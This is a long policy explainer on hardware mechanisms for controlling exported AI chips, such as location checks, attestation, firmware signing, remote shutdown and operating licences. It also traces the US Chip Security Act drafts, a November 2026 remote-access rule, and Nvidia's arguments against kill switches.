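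The US government briefly accepted the method in its export rules. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, companies applying for one kind of authorisation to receive chips had to be able to verify that the chips stayed in the intended country, and the rule listed signal delay as one way to do so. The authorisation was part of a wider set of rules from January 2025. In May of that year, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind those rules.

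Companies already use related methods for their own purposes. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracked its in-house AI chips and others in its data centres for security. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies use pings for data sovereignty, or keeping data in the country where the law or a customer requires it. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told the magazine that authenticated connections could establish whether the pings are correct. Google and the companies using pings have an advantage over an export agency because they run the equipment or have a contract with the company that does.

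The prototype evidence is limited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 but doesn't describe their design or results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reports a demonstration on an H100. This suggests that chips already on sale can run a location check. It doesn't show how often a worldwide system would wrongly place a chip outside its permitted area, which matters a great deal if each error leads to an investigation. Trade associations have asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would produce the evidence. A trial in a few countries would probably provide most of the evidence both sides need.

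Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the largest deployment so far. It uses telemetry and network delay to estimate where chips are running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Commerce Department approved almost nine times as many chips for China alone in the six months to May 2026. Nvidia has not published an error rate for the location estimates. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that the number of chips covered is little indication of how well the tool would prevent smuggling.

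In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the location requirements in the Chip Security Act new, untested and potentially unworkable. But the lawmaker Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could meet those requirements. Infobae, the Argentine news site that relayed the interview, notes that Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company never put anything in writing. His account is consistent with an earlier Nvidia statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

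Estimates of how long the work would take differ too. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to connect its chips to landmarks, since the chips already have the communications hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates locating chips by ping as highly feasible, but estimates that it would take two to four years. The longer estimate makes more sense for a system that has to satisfy rival governments than for one that gives export officials a list of chips to investigate.

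The system would be cheap by industry standards. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reported a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

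The government would also need people to act on the results. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, estimated that the House version of the Chip Security Act would require ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Each would cost an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

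In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the costs and benefits of the two methods they considered best, pings and physical inspections. They found pings more cost-effective, and CSET recommends a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections. A landmark can check thousands of chips at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to every site. But an inspector can visit a data centre whose chips have stopped replying and see whether they are still there.

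### Attestation and telemetry

Signal delay shows that some device is near a landmark, and attestation identifies which chip it is. The maker gives each chip a unique private key during manufacture and keeps a record linking the key to the chip. When the chip starts, a protected component computes a short numerical fingerprint of the firmware. A verifier then sends a random challenge, and the chip returns it with the fingerprint and a signature made with its private key. From this the verifier can tell which chip replied and whether its firmware matches a version the maker has published, but not what the firmware does.

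Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want proof that their data is being processed on genuine, correctly configured hardware. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia's monitoring tool supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two chip generations after the H100's. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a chip needs only a reliable way to prove its identity for its location to be checked, though stronger physical protection for the chip's key would make the result much more trustworthy.

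Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the secret key that identifies it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Distinguishing millions of chips as they age and run at different temperatures would be much harder.

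Software on the server collects a chip's telemetry and shows it to the operator, who may also send it to the maker. Customers install and manage Nvidia's version of this software themselves. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that, according to Nvidia, the software can only monitor chips and cannot disable them.

Knowing a chip's identity, location and power consumption does not fully reveal how it is being used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates verifying a chip's location from verifying who uses it and for what purpose. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre could pass every location check while a Chinese company trained a model on it remotely.

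### Signed firmware and the signing key

Firmware signing determines whose software a chip will run. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a private key, and the chip contains the matching public key, which the chip's owner can't change. When the chip starts, it uses the public key to check the signature and refuses firmware that fails. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. Makers use signing mainly to stop attackers from installing malicious firmware.

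The maker normally keeps the private key. An owner can't remove a restriction by rewriting the firmware, because the chip would reject the replacement. A government with legal power over the maker might also order it to sign a version with a new restriction, which could add an off switch to a chip that was made without one.

The maker's signature allows an update to be installed, but the data-centre operator usually decides when to install it and can decline. An operator who declines also goes without security fixes and may eventually be unable to run newer software. Keeping old firmware for years to avoid a hypothetical off switch therefore means accepting known security flaws.

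For a restriction to last, the chip must also prevent earlier firmware from being reinstalled, a feature known as rollback protection. Nvidia's H100 appears to have this feature, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges its current version probably not secure enough for verifying a treaty. If so, governments might have to wait for new chips. A state that owns the chips and has years to study them may be able to defeat protection that stops ordinary criminals.

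### A shutdown command sent over a network

A remote shutdown command needs a network path to the chip, software at the receiving end that recognises the command, and a way to confirm that the sender is authorised to issue it. If all three are present, the chip can stop within seconds. Remote shutdown is already routine in data centres, where operators turn their own servers on and off over a network.

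No public evidence shows that the H20, or any other Nvidia data-centre chip, accepts a shutdown command from Nvidia or the US government. In 2024, IAPS treated remote lockdown as a possible future step, separate from the location checks it thought feasible soon. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* says that earlier proposals to require kill switches or geofencing met strong industry resistance over cost, reliability and the effect on foreign sales, and either stalled or became much weaker. Geofencing is at least as hard to implement as a shutdown command, because the chip needs both a trustworthy estimate of its location and a mechanism that acts on it.

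A chip with a shutdown function keeps working unless it receives a command to stop. Someone has to decide to send that command, and a firewall or a broken cable could block it. This gives the owner some protection against the supplier's mistakes and indecision, but not against a deliberate and well-timed command.

### An operating licence that lapses

A chip that needs an operating licence is off by default, so an outsider can disable it by not renewing the licence. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out a version called offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They presented it as a way to let companies export chips that the rules would otherwise block. rebuilding.tech later listed it among the mechanisms that the US government could encourage by offering easier exports in return.

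The same year, James Petrie published a minimal design that a maker could deliver in a firmware update. In outline, offline licensing works as follows:

1. The licensor creates a small file that names a chip and states how much use it permits, and signs the file with a private key.
2. The operator loads the file onto the chip. The file can arrive over the internet or on a memory stick, which is why the method is called offline.
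3. The chip checks the signature and its own identity, then records the new allowance in protected memory.
4. The chip keeps track of its use. When the allowance runs out, it stops or slows down until it receives another valid file.

Petrie's design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, prevents rollback to older firmware and has secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. He thought existing chips with these features could support licences within a year, and that Nvidia's public documentation suggested the H100 had all of them. The doubts in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* about the H100's rollback protection apply to his proposal. Petrie acknowledged that a firmware version of his design would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though he expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

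The length of a licence largely determines how quickly the licensor can disable a chip by refusing to renew it. Suppose that each licence lasts 90 days and the licensor stops renewing them at a random moment. A chip will then run for another 45 days on average, and for 90 at most. A one-day licence would work almost as quickly as a shutdown command, but a fault at the licensor lasting more than a day could halt every chip that needed a renewal. A one-year licence would protect the owner from such faults but would be nearly useless for disabling chips in an emergency.

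A licence can also lapse without anyone deciding to stop the chip. The licensor may go bankrupt, lose its key, or argue with another government about whether to sign. Licences are therefore riskier for the owner than commands, which somebody has to send. Proposals to share the signing power among several governments would reduce the risk that one refuses for selfish reasons, but could increase the risk of delay.

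No AI chip on sale is known to have a government-controlled licence of this kind. Reuters reported in 2025 that stopping unlicensed chips from starting would be more complex than locating them. Companies have developed the location checks proposed in 2024 into working products. Licensing, proposed the same year, has gained a political sponsor in Foster but has had no public large-scale trial.

### Withdrawing a customer's access

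None of these mechanisms, not even a location check, is needed to cut off a user who rents the chips. Customers of a cloud company reach the hardware over the internet through an account, which the company can close and just as easily restore. The chips keep running, and the company can rent them to someone else.

A data-centre landlord has a cruder version of the same power, because it supplies the building and electricity for equipment its tenant may own. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip smuggling, ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. That is enough electricity for tens of thousands of AI chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A tenant that loses its contract keeps any chips it owns and may be able to install them elsewhere, but it must find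 another building with enough electricity and cooling.

Governments can use both kinds of company to reach a foreign user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. It describes restricting that access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. New Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that Congress was considering a bill to give the department explicit authority over these cloud rentals.

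These restrictions are Washington's most practical off switch, but they don't affect chips that a Chinese company owns and runs in China, which are the chips the Chinese regulator was asking about.

### A data centre with no outside connections

A state that fears remote interference can disconnect a data centre from all outside networks, an arrangement that engineers call an air gap. It gives very different protection against each mechanism:

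| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | In use where operators cooperate | The chip can't reply, so the check gives no location |
| Attestation | In commercial use | Someone would have to carry challenges in and signed answers out |
| Telemetry | In commercial use | The readings stay inside unless the operator exports them |
| Signed firmware update | In commercial use | Someone has to bring the update in |
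| Shutdown command from an outsider | No public evidence of it on Nvidia's chips | The command can't arrive |
| Operating licence | Proposed | The licence lapses unless someone brings in a renewal |
| Withdrawal of access | In commercial use | Remote customers can't connect anyway, but a landlord can still end a contract |

If a government disconnects a data centre ten days into a 90-day licence, the chips can run for another 80 days. The operator could ask for a year's worth of licences in advance, but the licensor could not then stop those chips for a year. Any advance supply of licences large enough to reassure the owner delays a remote shutdown for as long as the supply lasts.

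A verifier also cannot tell why a chip has failed to reply. Someone may have smuggled it to a forbidden country, it may have broken down, or it may be in a legal, air-gapped military data centre. The verifier would have to send an inspector or accept the operator's word, which is another reason to combine pings with inspections, as CSET recommends.

An air gap offers less protection against an undisclosed mechanism. Yuyuan Tantian's hypothetical chip would shut itself down when a physical condition crossed a threshold. It would need no message from outside, but its designer would have little control over when it stopped.

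Disconnecting a data centre also limits what it can do. A military laboratory can bring its data in by hand and train a model in isolation, but a company that answers millions of customers' questions over the internet has to keep some connections open, however strictly it controls them. A state can therefore protect its most sensitive computing from remote commands fairly easily, while much of its commercial AI industry stays exposed to any shutdown function its chips might contain.

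## What would the US chip-security bills require?

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to account for where the chips end up. Bill Foster's plan of May 2025 would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Act in the House on 15 May, a week after the Senate bill. Foster was an original sponsor, according to the House bill's official record, although the bill did not include his proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting.

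A foreign government that buys American chips has to judge whether Congress rejected the boot lock or postponed it. The answer depends partly on the bills' wording, which changed several times between May 2025 and December 2026.

### The bill as introduced

The House bill of May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce would have been allowed to check who owned exported chips and where they were, and to keep a register of them.

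In the second stage, Commerce was to study additional mechanisms within a year, including workload checks and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it in exported chips within another two years.

The bill didn't require a kill switch, but officials could have required one without another vote in Congress. They would only have had to conclude that disabling smuggled chips was appropriate, and the requirement would have followed within about three years of enactment. The restriction to illicitly acquired chips is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody knows at the time of export which chips will be smuggled, so all of them would probably need a way to be disabled.

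This was still the official text when the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July. The regulator relied on unnamed experts to support its worry about remote shutdown and never mentioned the second stage, which would have been better evidence.

### The draft of July 2025

By then a replacement text existed. The draft substitute, dated 15 July 2025, is a marked-up copy of the introduced bill, and it lists what would count as a chip security mechanism:

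- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce thinks can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The bill as introduced would have required exporters to ship chips "outfitted with" location verification. The draft changed this to "secured by", so an exporter might comply by sending an auditor, without altering the chip. An American cloud company could use the certification option for its data centres abroad. A Chinese company running its own chips probably could not, and would have to admit auditors or answer pings unless Commerce accepted another method.

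The draft doubled the main deadline to a year. It also appears to remove workload checks and the phrase "modify the functionality" from the list of things to study. Neither is in the 2026 House text. For later enhancements, Commerce would develop incentives, such as faster licence processing. But the draft still obliged Commerce to require any enhancement it found appropriate.

Its most important addition was a clause that bars reading the Act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is broad enough to cover mechanisms that slow a chip down as well as ones that stop it.

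The clause predates the summons by sixteen days, so it can't have been a response. It was more likely meant for American chipmakers, which had fought earlier proposals for kill switches and geofencing. Huizenga later said industry feedback had improved the bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

### From committee to the defence bill

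The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised substitute on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to the legislative tracking service FastDemocracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which may have been an earlier step in the same meeting. The title refers to the indictment a week earlier of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

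The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States exported advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them. John Moolenaar, who chaired the separate committee on China, praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". That aim is broader than catching smugglers, and a Chinese official could quote his statement.

The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million cost estimate, published on 1 May, covers only the government's own staff. The office put the cost to companies of supplying information below $214 million, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate on the private sector as expensive. Because that law doesn't count conditions for obtaining an export licence as mandates, the estimate leaves out most of what chipmakers might spend on the security mechanisms. The office also expected Commerce to refuse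 more export licences under the bill.

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. He had drafted a similar amendment the year before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it planned to propose, publish draft regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year.

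The June amendment is less strict than the committee version in two ways. The committee version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), while the amendment requires them only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations. The committee version also required Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require these reports.

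| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the exporter must provide | Location verification on the chip | Location verification, by audit, certification, pings or another method | Any mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion |
| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | Yes | Apparently removed | No |
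| Later enhancements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Act does not direct Commerce to require them | Act does not direct Commerce to require them |

The amendment would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion and US foreign policy objectives. Commerce could also demand information about exported chips from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing them. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

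The amendment makes no exception for chips that Chinese companies buy legally. An approved shipment to Tencent would need a security mechanism just as a shipment to Malaysia would. The amendment would not apply to chips already in Chinese data centres unless someone re-exported them or transferred them within China.

The Senate took up the Act through its own defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee advanced by 18 votes to 9 (*SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In July, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments, according to a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks (*Tech*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).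 By November, the Senate version contained all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Eastland, citing anonymous sources, reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defence bill. The sources said negotiators had made few changes and might release the text within days. The final wording of the kill-switch clause was therefore not yet public. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

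Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the Act's chances were good. President Trump had not endorsed the chip measures, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought he would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill because he wanted the military spending (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). The controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had led to hearings in early December and also gave the chip bills momentum, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

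The two bills being considered alongside the Chip Security Act deal with sales. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Match Act would push allied countries to limit their sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose American controls on those allies' companies if negotiations failed.

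Another bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips, but Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the previous year's defence bill. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed, would reward whistleblowers who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

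### What "does not direct" leaves open

FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that lobbied for the Act, overstated the strength of the kill-switch clause. Its *Action Alert* (2026) told members of Congress that the clause "ensures" that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The House amendment provides only that nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that affect how chips function.

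Lawyers call this clause a rule of construction, meaning an instruction on how to read the rest of a law. If a senator claimed that a duty to detect smuggled chips implied a duty to disable them, Commerce could cite the clause and refuse. But the clause doesn't stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under some power it already has. To forbid that, Congress would have to write that the Secretary may not require one.

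A small change elsewhere in the Act weakened the clause further. The July 2025 draft obliged Commerce to require any enhancement it found appropriate, and the clause excluded kill switches from that obligation. By March 2026 the committee had replaced "shall" with "may", so Commerce would be allowed to require enhancements but not obliged to. Because the clause covers only what the Act directs Commerce to do, it does not limit what the Act permits.

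A chipmaker could still argue in court that the Act gives no authority for a kill switch, because the mechanisms it names only locate a chip. The clause would support this argument too, as evidence that Congress had considered kill switches and had not wanted them. The chipmaker might well win, but Commerce could reply that its study of enhancements may cover "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A foreign state would have to rely on an American company to bring the case.

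Commerce also has powers outside the Act. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to many destinations, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that the law gives applicants no presumption of approval. Commerce can usually attach conditions to a sale it has the power to refuse, as it did when it required American testing of each H200 bound for China. In principle, it could approve only chips that had a shutdown function. The chipmaker could then decline the sale, as could a buyer that knew of the condition. The House amendment expressly preserves the other enforcement powers of Commerce and every other federal agency.

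The cybersecurity wording also became looser. The July 2025 draft covered mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, while the June 2026 amendment covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

Even an outright ban on kill switches would not have answered the Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia, which were about hidden access. The clause concerns what Commerce might openly require by regulation. A company and an intelligence agency could make a secret arrangement without the Chip Security Act, and a later Congress could repeal a ban. But a ban would have given American diplomats something much clearer to show other governments, and the sponsors would have given up little by including one if they were sure they never wanted a kill switch.

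### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics of the Act say a compulsory security mechanism could make chips less secure, which is the main argument of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis. A chip that proves its location over a network needs a secret key and software that answers outside messages, and attackers can target both. Commerce's optional register would also list the location and user of every exported chip, making it a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

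The sponsors have addressed part of this objection in the text. When Commerce develops enhancements, it must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, and an exporter might avoid the electronic method by using audits. The objection is stronger against kill switches than against location checks, because an attacker who controlled a kill switch could stop a data centre, while one who broke a location check would mainly learn or falsify where some chips were. This helps explain why the sponsors were willing to disclaim kill switches.

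A second worry is that customers who dislike American supervision may buy Chinese chips instead. The sponsors expect sales to friendly countries to rise. According to the introduced bill, security mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partners. The June amendment requires Commerce to recommend any such loosening and to assess foreign competitors' chips every year. It also lets the department waive the requirements, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and finding that the requirements place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that the department's other export powers have not dealt with the foreign competition.

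Neither side has good evidence about sales. Nvidia's lost sales in China are a poor guide to how buyers elsewhere would react, because they were probably due more to industrial policy than to tracking. A Malaysian data centre might welcome a location check if accepting it meant getting chips sooner, but a Chinese company could not expect that benefit.

The industry has also called the methods untested. The sponsors can reply that the amendment requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law and does not direct Commerce to mandate physical changes to hardware. Nvidia weakened the objection, at least for data centres that cooperate, when it announced on 30 November that foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking software.

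Rehman, by contrast, criticises the Act as too slow and too easy to evade. She says she has no legal experience, but her main points are easy to check against the text. The Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could hide the evidence before the auditor arrived. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels. This might have fooled an auditor who came on a known date and only counted boxes.

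Rehman also calculates that Commerce might not require improved mechanisms until four years after enactment, because the assessment could take up to two years and the requirement up to another two. If the first mechanisms catch few smugglers, lawmakers will have several years to argue for something stronger.

### Foster's operating licence

Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require an active licence to run a chip, according to ynet. The boot lock in his 2025 plan would check for permission when a chip starts, so a chip that had already started could keep running. The new bill would revive that idea and could go further, because an operating licence can expire while the chip is in use.

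Such a licence would hinder a chip's functionality in exactly the sense that the Chip Security Act's clause describes. The clause would not stop Congress from requiring one in a later law, because it governs only how people read that Act.

It is uncertain whether Foster's bill will pass. His party will control both chambers from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues put its majorities at 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. But the Chip Security Act won its unanimous committee vote after its sponsors had ruled out kill switches, and many of those supporters might not vote for an operating licence. Chipmakers would probably fight the licence much harder than a location check that they can satisfy with an audit.

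Foster, then, thinks Congress has only postponed the boot lock. A foreign government shouldn't treat one congressman's intentions as American policy. But Foster is an original sponsor of the Act, and he now plans to seek a law requiring the kind of control that the Act avoids ordering, so Beijing can reasonably see location checks as a possible first step.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

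While Congress negotiated over exported chips, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. It released the rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. This is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s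 or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several linked data centres, because Commerce counts them together. It also can't rent through a middleman who trains the model on its behalf. If a data centre refuses to give a supplier information about its customers, the supplier must assume that the use is prohibited. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

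Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing future supplies of American chips. The chips they already have will keep working, because Commerce cannot stop them and relies on the owners' need to buy more to enforce the rule.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if Commerce receives the required reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence requirement now also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

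Commerce's justification for the rule is relevant to the kill-switch clause. The department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over such services. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce seemed to accept at the time that it needed a change in the law. Congress had not passed the bill by November, and Commerce issued the rule anyway.

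The rule describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. This is defensible, because the licence requirement formally applies to the supply of chips, and a court may agree. But the episode shows that Commerce can quickly broaden its view of its own powers when the White House wants it to. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A foreign government hoping to rely on the absence of any order to require kill switches would have noticed that a similar absence did little to restrain Commerce here.

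The day after the rule's release, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Global Times. He also accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries. The newspaper quoted Chen Hong of East China Normal University, who said the rule turned domestic export controls into control over digital infrastructure worldwide and complained that American companies had kept exemptions.

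Chen was speaking to a state newspaper and left out the smuggling that gave Washington a reason to act, but his description of the rule's reach is fair. A Malaysian company that owns its chips and rents them to a Chinese customer in Malaysia now has to consider whether it needs American permission, even if neither company has an office in the United States. Guo was objecting to a power that Washington had announced openly, whereas the Chinese regulator had asked in July 2025 about functions that might be hidden inside a chip.

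## Why does Nvidia reject kill switches, and does its case hold?

In his August 2025 post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, claimed that the company's chips have no kill switches and that they should not have any. He supported the first, factual claim only with the company's word. He spent most of the post arguing for the second, which readers can assess for themselves.

Nvidia wrote the post for two governments. According to 3DTested, it published the post in English and Chinese less than a week after the Chinese regulator's summons. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* read it as a reply to American lawmakers as well as to Beijing. Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's denial that its chips had kill switches. Its argument against adding them was more useful in Congress, where the Chip Security Act, as introduced, could still have led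 officials to require one. If they did, the denial would no longer be true of the chips Nvidia sold next.

### Reber's argument

Reber starts from defence in depth, the engineering principle of protecting a system with several layers of safeguards so that no single weakness can bring it down. A kill switch bypasses those layers, because whoever controls it can stop the chip however well the owner guards the data centre. Reber calls this a single point of failure. Nvidia's post lists machines that contain its graphics processors and could therefore fail, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines.

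The list exaggerates the stakes, since the American proposals concern powerful AI chips, which casino machines don't need. But the point is still a good one for data centres. Nvidia already holds one dangerous secret, the private key it uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole that key could prepare firmware that disables a chip, but would still have to get data-centre operators to install it. If chips accepted a shutdown command over a network, a thief with the key to that command could stop thousands of them without anyone's help.

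If chips needed an operating licence instead, someone who stole the licensor's key could forge permissions to keep chips running that ought to stop. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licences ran out. Reber's objection therefore applies fully to a shutdown command and to very short licences, but much less to long ones.

Reber also assumes that attackers would find any built-in control, and he calls kill switches a gift to hackers. He cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary computer processors that let programs read data they should not have been able to reach, as dangers that governments and industry worked together to remove. Those flaws were accidental, so they are weak evidence about deliberate controls. They are better evidence that processor makers can overlook serious flaws for years and might overlook one in a kill switch too,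 though Reber doesn't spell this out.

He writes that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That is a fair answer to the Chinese regulator, but Congress was discussing a control that everyone would know about. Its designers could keep only the key secret and publish the design for outside experts to test, which would make flaws less likely, though still possible. A foreign owner would also have to worry about the people who lawfully held the key, and testing would not help with that.

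Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Even a perfectly secure switch might do this just as effectively, because foreign buyers would know that it worked. This is probably his strongest argument, though Nvidia's lost sales in China are a poor measure of its strength.

Finally, Reber had to explain why Nvidia could offer monitoring software while rejecting kill switches. Some people had cited phone features that let an owner find or erase a lost phone. He replied that those features are optional and controlled by the user, while a hardwired kill switch is a permanent flaw that the user can't remove. He compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

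This contrast combines several differences that don't always occur together. Software can be compulsory, and a buyer can knowingly agree to a hardware feature. James Petrie's proposed operating licence could arrive in a firmware update, so it would not be hardwired, but the owner still could not remove it. Owners care about who can refuse or reverse the control. On that test, a compulsory firmware licence is as objectionable as a switch built into the chip, and Reber's reasons for accepting software don't apply to it.

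### The Clipper chip

Reber's own historical example, the Clipper chip, contradicts his claim that until recently nobody questioned the principle that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them. In April 1993 the US government announced the chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen.

The arrangement was called key escrow. Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split between two agencies, so neither could unlock a call alone. With each encrypted call, the chip sent a small block of data containing its identity and a locked copy of the key for that call. Investigators with permission to tap the line would read the identity, get both halves of the chip's key from the agencies and combine them to unlock the call.

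The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the block had a valid checksum (a number computed from the rest of the data to reveal errors or tampering). In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could have a computer try fake blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators would get nothing useful from the block.

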